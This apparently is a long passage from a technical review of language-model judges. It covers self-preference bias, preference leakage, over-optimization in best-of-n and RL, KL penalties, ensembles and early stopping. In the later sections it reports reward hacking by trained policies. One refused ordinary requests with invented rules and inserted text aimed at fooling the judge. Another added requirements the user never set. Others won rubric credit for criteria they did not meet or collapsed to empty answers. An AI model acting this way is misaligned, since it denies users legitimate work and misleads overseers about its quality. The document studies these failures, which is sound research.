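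Awuni and colleagues tested whether this extends to related models by recording the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The averages correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and 4 for the others. In a statistical model that accounted for quality, length and style, answers from the judge's family had about 35% higher odds of winning. When the researchers also accounted for the probability the judge assigned, the figure fell to about 12%.

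Predictability therefore overlaps with much of the family preference but may not cause it. A correct, clearly written answer may be both better and easier to predict. A direct test would need answers of equal quality that differ only in how predictable they are to the judge.

The third explanation is the policy's training data. A policy can come to resemble a judge from another company if it learned from that judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) studied cases where the judge and the model that generated the training data were the same, where one had inherited from the other, and where both came from the same family. They found that judges favored policies trained on the related model's data. This bias is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference because a Mistral model trained on GPT's answers has no obvious connection to a GPT judge.

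### When the labeling judge also scores the result

In many alignment studies, the policy learns from a judge's preferences. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes RLAIF, which replaces human annotators with a prompted language model, and self-rewarding models, which judge their own answers during training. If the same model then judges the comparisons behind the win-rate, part of any improvement may come from the policy becoming more like that model.

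Suppose people would prefer method A's answers to the baseline's on 52% of prompts and method B's on 54%. Method A learned from labels by the same judge that computes the win-rate, and method B from human labels. A's resemblance to the judge might add 7 points to its win-rate, which is close to the average family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. A would then score 59% and B 54%, and researchers relying on the judge would recommend the worse method.

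The effect of labels could be smaller, because the evidence on preference leakage comes from policies trained on text written by a related model, whereas a labeling judge might only choose between answers that the policy wrote itself. Each choice can still favor the answer more familiar to the judge, but none of these studies measured how much these choices make the policy resemble the judge over time.

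The baseline can also be related to the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge, so self-preference would lower the policies' win-rates. The win-rate of a policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers might fall less, because its answers would resemble the judge's own.

A held-out judge from a family unrelated to the policy, the baseline and the labeling judge removes these direct advantages. If method A's lead disappears with such a judge, resemblance to the labeling judge is a plausible explanation. But the new judge may have different preferences, so human labels on some of the same comparisons would be better evidence.

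Switching to a judge from another model family doesn't remove biases that many judges share, such as the preference for Markdown that Soumik found in four of five judges. The new judge may also have learned from the same model as the policy, and outsiders can't check this if its developer doesn't disclose the training data. An outside judge can also favor one of the other families. GPT-6 Luna, for example, favored Anthropic's models more than human voters did.

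*Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested a related remedy, having a second model check the first judge's verdict. A checker from the same family recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias, and the best checker from another family depended on the type of bias. On factual questions with misleading cues, DeepSeek-V3 was right only 50.5% of the time when the cue appealed to authority, while Kimi-K2.5 was right 97% of the time when the cue was a distraction. No model reached 91% on every type of bias, so an evaluator would need to know which bias to expect before choosing a judge from another family.

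## Why optimizing against a judge widens the gap

Training a policy on a judge's verdicts favors the answers that the judge scores highly, and some of those answers score highly because of the judge's mistakes. A judge with tolerable error rates on fixed models can therefore have much higher error rates on a policy that developers selected or trained with its verdicts. Developers can check the finished policy with a judge from another model family, but that doesn't undo what the policy learned from the first judge.

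### High scores and high errors

The score s that a judge gives an answer is the sum of three parts:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here q is the answer's quality according to the target. The bias b is the number of points the judge consistently adds or subtracts for features such as length or Markdown, and the noise ε is all remaining error. Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about the tax form.

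| Answer | Quality | Bias | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | +1 | +1 | 8 |
| C | 5 | +1 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The judge picks B, whose score is 2 points above the average of the four answers. B's quality is only half a point above average, and A is better. The judge overrates the four answers by 0.5 points on average, but it overrates B by 2 points.

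If the model gave one of the four answers at random, the judge's error would average +0.5. A comparison with a baseline would be fair if the baseline's average error were similar. Picking the highest-scoring answer removes this balance because it favors answers with large positive errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that an error shared by every answer to a prompt does no harm here, since it doesn't change which answer scores highest.

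Training has the same effect more gradually, by making high-scoring answers more likely. The policy can learn to exploit a consistent scoring error, such as a bonus for Markdown, on every prompt, though it can't easily reproduce a one-off error that happened to favor a single answer.

### The best of 16 answers

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one that the judge scores highest. Suppose a researcher uses the same judge to compare the best of 16 answers with one new answer from the same model. Each of the 17 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, and 16 of them are in the best-of-16 sample, so best-of-16 has a proxy win-rate of 16/17, or 94%.

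This result doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. A judge that assigned random scores would also give a win-rate of 94%, although the target win-rate would be 50%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves the general formula, n/(n + 1), and shows that no other policy with the same KL divergence can beat this proxy win-rate by as much as one percentage point.

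The target win-rate depends on how closely scores follow quality. Suppose that both are normally distributed over a model's answers to a prompt, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Then

$$q = \rho\, s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z$$

where z is an independent standard normal variable. The highest of 16 standard normal scores has a mean of 1.77 and a variance of 0.30. The chosen answer's quality therefore has a mean of 1.77ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ² + 0.30ρ². The random answer's quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The difference between them is close to normal, with a mean of 1.77ρ and a variance of 2 − 0.70ρ², so

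$$\text{target win-rate} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.77\rho}{\sqrt{2 - 0.70\rho^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With ρ = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.885/1.351 = 0.655, which gives a target win-rate of about 74%. With ρ = 0.2 it is 0.354/1.404 = 0.252, which gives about 60%. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| n | Proxy win-rate | Target win-rate, ρ = 0.5 | Target win-rate, ρ = 0.2 | KL divergence |
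|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 56% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 74% | 60% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 81% | 63% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 89% | 68% | 5.91 |

The gap between the two win-rates eventually stops growing because neither can exceed 100%, but the gap between the chosen answer's score and its quality keeps growing. With ρ = 0.5, the score is 0.88 standard deviations above the quality at n = 16 and 1.62 above it at n = 1,000.

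The last column uses the standard formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers to a prompt, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, no matter how many samples it draws.

Real judges can have correlations in this range. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with the reference, which would mean a target win-rate of about 63% for the best of 16. The normal model also predicts that a judge's recovery, the share of the possible gain it captures, equals its within-prompt correlation. Measured recovery was close to this, at 21% for a correlation of 0.27, 30% for 0.30 and 69% for 0.70. GPT-5's many ties probably explain part of the gap between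 its 21% recovery and the predicted 27%.

Selection also changes the judge's error rates. When comparing two random answers from one model, a judge with ρ = 0.5 picks the better one 67% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π). At that accuracy, the best-of-16 policy's target win-rate of 74% would become a proxy win-rate of only 58%, but the actual proxy win-rate is 94%. The policy loses 26% of the comparisons, but the judge marks only 6% as losses, so it identifies fewer than a quarter of the true losses. Validating the judge on random answers would therefore suggest that it understates leads, although it greatly overstates this one.

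### When quality falls

In the normal model, quality never falls. More samples raise the target win-rate every time, only by less than the judge reports. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. If a score is quality plus independent normal noise, each extra point of score brings this much extra quality on average:

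$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, that is a quarter of a point. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise can't explain over-optimization, where the result on the target gets worse as the proxy score rises.

Heavy-tailed errors are one possible explanation. A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such errors, a policy can raise its score without limit while hardly moving from its starting point and without improving.

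Suppose the probability of an error above t points is 1/t³, so one answer in a million has an error above 100. If a policy produced such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by at least a point, but its average quality would hardly change and its KL divergence from the original policy would be only 0.08. If it instead produced answers with errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 times, its average score would also rise by at least a point, with a KL divergence of 0.002. But if errors were normally distributed, raising the average error by one standard deviation would take a KL divergence of at least 0.5.

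Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. They examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for strings of text with extreme scores found little to exploit. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of possible texts.

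If errors are light-tailed, something else must cause over-optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is that errors depend on answer quality. They describe a case where only mediocre answers have scoring errors, which can be positive or negative and average zero. Almost all very high scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because such errors are more common than exceptional answers.

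Another explanation is that optimization produces answers unlike those the judge was trained to assess, which Gao and colleagues call extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge learns to reward length. A policy trained on its scores then writes answers far longer than any in that data, to the point where extra length doesn't help or even does harm. Measuring the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reveal this problem. Beaver-7B's preference for empty answers may be a similar case.

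### The curves from 2022

Collecting enough human labels to measure over-optimization would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a gold judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold judge's score changed.

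With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting policy fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly that gain disappears. Their values depend on the method and proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight. The researchers suggest that regressional Goodhart lowers α, while extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for β.

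Setting the slope to zero gives the turning points:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For example, a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25 peaks at d = 2, where the gold score has risen by 1 standard deviation. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, the gain has fallen to zero. The proxy score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

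Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they were harder to exploit. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, regardless of size. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

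Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. KL divergence therefore isn't a consistent measure of optimization across methods, and a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

One prompt in the study is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, and again among 1,000, the top answer was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole. The gold judge scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold judge made a mistake too. Results on a single question are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

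### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data delayed over-optimization, but they had no clear formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. Let K be the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the policy may reach, and M the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Then the gain in true reward obeys

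$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this model, the true rewards of different answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain is at most about √min(K, log M), ignoring constants.

The bound combines two separate arguments. The first concerns the divergence budget. Under the starting policy, the reward has a normal distribution, and a standard inequality limits how far a policy with budget K can raise its average. For any positive number t,

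$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The policy can't gain more than this, even with a perfect judge.

The second argument bounds the expected gain by the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the current prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, the policy finds the highest-reward answer among the 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

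Whichever limit is lower applies. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, so the bound can be tightened by at most a constant factor in this model. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The bound implies that the divergence budget should grow roughly as log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one allows more optimization than the data can support. The table shows the bound for a made-up p = 0.01 and the number of best-of-n samples that would use up the budget.

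| Comparisons (M) | Useful budget, log(1 + 2pM) | Largest possible gain | Best-of-n samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ | 550 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ | 54,000 |

A hundred times more data raises the largest possible gain by only 37%. The number of samples worth drawing grows almost in proportion to the data, but each additional sample adds less than the one before.

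To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold judge. It labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. On 128 new prompts, they had each proxy choose from up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

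For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is good evidence that extra data bring steeply diminishing returns, but not that the square root is right. √log M and log M are hard to distinguish because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the tested range. Log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when labels were noisy, while √log M fitted the two larger proxies significantly better when labels were noiseless.

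The stopping rule has less support than the formula for the peak. The fits show how high the peak is for a given amount of data, not whether it occurs at a KL divergence near log(pM). Developers also can't get an exact stopping point from the rule, because they don't know p and the rule omits constants. The experiments didn't include policy training. Apart from best-of-n, they only reweighted answers that the starting policy had already written.

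Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, question whether gains follow √KL. They show that the best possible policy under a KL penalty gains exactly the penalty's weight times the sum of the KL divergences between the old and new policies in both directions. For normally distributed rewards, this equals σ√(2K), the limit that Aouad and colleagues derive, so the disagreement concerns rewards with other distributions.

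Both the 2022 study and the 2026 study used a model as the gold standard instead of human preferences. Their curves show how far a policy can optimize one model's scores before another model's scores stop improving. Gao and colleagues warn that labels can also differ from what people really want, which their experiment couldn't capture. The choice of gold judge can also matter a great deal. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a policy could therefore easily improve according to one judge and get worse according to the other.

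### KL penalties

The usual defense against over-optimization is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to answers on which the judge is still accurate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between optimizing a proxy and optimizing the true reward grows as the judge's errors grow and as the penalty weakens.

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage, but it may work no better than stopping training earlier. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy reached, but the proxy score at any given divergence was higher with a penalty than without one. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

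The penalty also depends only on how far the policy moves, not on whether the move exploits an error. When the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them while barely increasing the KL divergence. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot control, Huang and colleagues proved that a penalty based on χ² divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. χ² divergence is the average ratio of new to old probability, minus 1, whereas KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. In the earlier example, where the share of certain answers rose from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the χ² divergence is about 100.

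Another option is to change the penalty during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a penalty that weakened over time worked notably better than a fixed one. Reference resets worked better still. The penalty measures the policy's distance from a frozen copy, and resets periodically replace that copy with the current policy. The paper attributes the improvement to resets keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model is accurate, though this helps only if the policy has reached such a region before the reset.

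### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several judges, which makes it harder for an answer to win by exploiting one judge's peculiarities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the ideal result and the result of optimizing the average of n reward models shrinks as 1/√n. This requires the models' errors to cancel out, but judges trained on similar data often share errors.

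Afrin and Shihab derive a bound on how much an ensemble of judges overrates the answer it chooses. If the errors have light tails, the chosen answer's score exceeds its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any offset shared by all answers to the prompt. Here n is the number of answers to choose from, and v is the variance of one judge's errors divided by the number of independent judges the ensemble is worth. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only two independent ones, and the bound is only 29% lower than for a single judge.

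Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. Suppose every judge gives 8 points to a confident but wrong answer that deserves 5. Accurate judges would give the same scores to an answer that deserves 8. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish such cases without further assumptions, so an evaluator needs outside evidence of quality.

They also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems with known answers, where a small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems. Choosing solutions by the average score of five judges gave a correct one on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. The ensemble also overstated scores substantially less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges was clearly better than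 a plain average at finding correct solutions. The model rarely solved these problems, so the figures may not carry over to stronger models.

### Early stopping

Early stopping ends the optimization near the peak of the target score. It requires no change to the judge or the training method, but the developer has to know where the peak is, and the proxy score doesn't show that. The 2022 curves could predict the peak from a few measurements at low KL divergence, but these would have to be measurements of the target score, which for most purposes means collecting human judgments. The 2026 formula doesn't need these measurements, but it gives only a rough rate of growth.

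Stopping optimization at the peak also can't recover the gain already lost to noise. In the best-of-16 example with ρ = 0.5, quality is still rising, but the proxy win-rate is already 20 points too high. A developer who stops at the right time has a better policy but still can't rely on the judge's estimate of how much better it is.

Collecting new labels on the policy's current answers and retraining the judge can move the peak further out. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score, or about 1.4βd for four stages. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances d add up, neither of which they tested. New labels would leave α unchanged, so the loss from ordinary noise would remain.

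## Training experiments where the win-rate rose and the target did not

Developers can stop training at the right point only if they track something other than the proxy score. Several studies from 2026 tracked a second measure while training policies against a judge. One used benchmark accuracy, another used a gold judge, and a third used a panel of stronger models. None of these directly measures what people prefer, but each can show that a policy is learning to raise its judge's score and little else.

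### High win-rates and lost accuracy

Oh and colleagues tested whether choosing training pairs carefully works better than choosing them at random. They ran online DPO on four small policies with judges from four families. DeBERTa is an older reward model, included as a weak judge, Skywork is a newer and stronger one, and Beaver-7B focuses on safety. The fourth was GPT-5, prompted to judge, in three sizes. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general requests, with 10,000 training pairs for each.

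Oh and colleagues first trained every policy on example answers and used that version as the baseline. After further training, they measured the win-rate with the same judge that had labeled the pairs, and the change in average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks covering subjects such as school science and common sense.

The run that ended in empty answers paired Gemma-2B with Beaver-7B on the harmlessness prompts. Oh and colleagues sampled answers to 16 prompts during the run and reported win-rates for its start and end.

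| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty answers | Proxy win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | – |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | – |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

A safety-focused reward model preferred an empty answer when the request was dangerous, perhaps because an empty answer contains nothing harmful. When trained with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B instead learned to write sentences unrelated to the prompt. For example, it answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election.

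Most runs didn't break down so visibly. The next table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on the harmlessness prompts, averaged over three runs with randomly chosen training pairs.

| Judge | Proxy win-rate | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 97.9% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | +0.5 points |
| Skywork | 60.9% | +1.2 points |
| Beaver-7B | 60.2% | 0.0 points |

Anyone choosing between these policies by win-rate would pick the one trained with DeBERTa, the only one that clearly lost accuracy. The loss varied little between runs (standard deviation 1.5 points). But a high win-rate doesn't by itself indicate a loss of accuracy. The policy trained with GPT-5-mini won 85.1% of its comparisons and lost no accuracy. On the helpfulness prompts, even DeBERTa produced a policy with an 89.0% win-rate and slightly higher accuracy than before.

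Some of the largest average losses each come from a single run. Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points on average with Beaver-7B and random pairs, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with two runs that hardly changed and one that lost about 30 points. Selecting pairs carefully avoided the large loss in this case, but each training cycle took about 20 times as long and the win-rate did not consistently improve.

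A stronger judge didn't always prevent such losses. On general requests, three policies trained with Skywork on random pairs lost 9 to 10 points on average, again with very large differences between runs. However, their average win-rates were only 43% to 53%, too low to make these policies look successful.

Oh and colleagues collected no human votes, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure preference. People might well prefer a policy that handles dangerous requests better even if it does slightly worse on school science. The benchmark harness also compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options, so it doesn't test whether the model can still write a usable answer.

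Each judge scored only the policy it had trained, so the gap between 97.9% and 60.9% reflects differences between the policies as well as between the judges. Skywork might have given the DeBERTa policy a very low win-rate, but the study didn't test this. All the policies had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may behave differently.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

A gold judge can score open-ended writing, unlike a multiple-choice benchmark. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. The small judges then rewarded three policies during reinforcement learning. Throughout training, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to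 1,000 new prompts.

The small non-reasoning judges output a score immediately, while the small reasoning judges first wrote out their thinking. The main reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the judges had learned by measuring their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table compares these figures with the policies' gold scores late in training.

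| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.897 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

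Two judges with agreement of 0.860 and 0.859 led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge would work as a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the judges used for reinforcement learning, mentions a similar mismatch. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, but trained better policies.

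By the end of training, nearly all policies received scores close to 9 from their own judges. With non-reasoning judges of every size, the gold score first rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, and a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges that had imitated the gold judge, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

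A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to raise its gold score by refusing ordinary requests, citing rules it had made up, and adding text designed to make a judge rate the refusal as correct. The rising score had looked like a solution to over-optimization until the researchers read the answers. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

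The same answers also worked on Arena-Hard v2, which uses different prompts and pairwise comparisons. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy had a win-rate of 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025, and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's other prompts, the policy's win-rate was only 39.1%.

A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the other prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its answers contained text aimed at the judge, including requirements that the user had never set but that the answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. The scores already included style control, which didn't remove the advantage.

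When the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, over-optimization is the likely explanation. But the gold judge's failure shows that when both scores rise, the policy may have either improved or found a weakness that both judges share. *Checking the Checkers* says that the reasoning judges moved the exploitation to the gold judge.

A shared weakness is plausible because the successful judges had learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning. A policy that learns to mislead a close imitation has a good chance of misleading the original. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had learned from scores alone didn't get high gold scores, which fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, so the result doesn't show whether judges from other developers would have been misled too.

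The study used no human raters. That matters less than usual, because hardly anyone who asks for a short essay wants a refusal with an invented reason. A more serious limitation is that the results near 90% come from the Llama policies, and the Qwen policies trained in the same way scored lower on Arena-Hard.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A rubric seems to leave less room for such tricks because the judge checks specific criteria instead of giving an overall impression. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and science questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, with criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. The training judge marked each criterion met or not met, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned.

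The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, and another used gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Any difference between the training judge's reward and the panel's therefore came from how the judges applied the criteria.

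Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92.1% in both fields. The weak judge's mistakes mostly favored the policy. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, so it already overstated the share of criteria met by about 15 points. In medicine, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%, an overstatement of 3.5 points.

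To see whether training increased such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. At each checkpoint, 25 training iterations apart, they calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria between two checkpoints, and all three panel models reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that only two models reject doesn't count, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

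| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, most of the late gains in reward under the weak judge were for criteria that the answers didn't meet. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% on medical questions and rose by about 25 points, so the pattern isn't limited to small policies.

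The increase could have grown out of chance errors, without the policy exploiting the judge more at each step. Once real improvements become rare, the same number of chance errors by the judge makes up a larger share of the new credit. The reward curves are more direct evidence. On medical questions, the panel's score (the target) for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, about halfway through the run, and then drifted down to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept climbing.

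The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Training with the strong judge raised the score to 31.9%, and it stayed close to that level.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases in which the training judge wrongly gave credit. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, the answer only implied what it should have stated, and in the remaining 29.4%, it made a related point instead of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

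The panel also disagrees with human experts on some criteria. Measured against expert marks on about 3,200 criteria per field, the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The strong training judge scored about 80, and the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge was therefore as close to the experts as the panel was on this test, so its agreement with the panel during training may partly reflect shared errors.

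*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same divergence using a single stronger judge from another model family as the reference. The reference judge scored the policy every 20 steps. Its score rose, peaked and declined, while the training judge's score kept improving and that judge wrongly credited more and more criteria. The paper argues that a constant bias would only have shifted the reference curve, not made it decline. It proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a policy can't rely on a fixed template to earn credit.

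### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of stalled progress that needs no outside judge. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, compares the policy's answers when it can see the rubric with its answers when it can't.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric in its instructions and writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric. With ℓ for the average log probability per token (a word or part of one), the gap is

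$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\,\big]$$

Suppose the tokens in these answers have a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the second probability to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy now writes much the same without the rubric as with it.

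The comparison makes sense only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good, which they did in the two runs with the weak judge. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric, about twice the trained policy's best score without it.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

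However, stopping at the right time would have improved the policy only slightly in these runs. In tests on medical questions with three policy sizes, the panel's score was at most 0.13% below its peak when the checkpoint was chosen by the gap, and 0.45% to 1.81% below when it was chosen by the training judge's score. The panel's score mostly leveled off instead of collapsing, so stopping late wasted computing time more than it harmed the policy.

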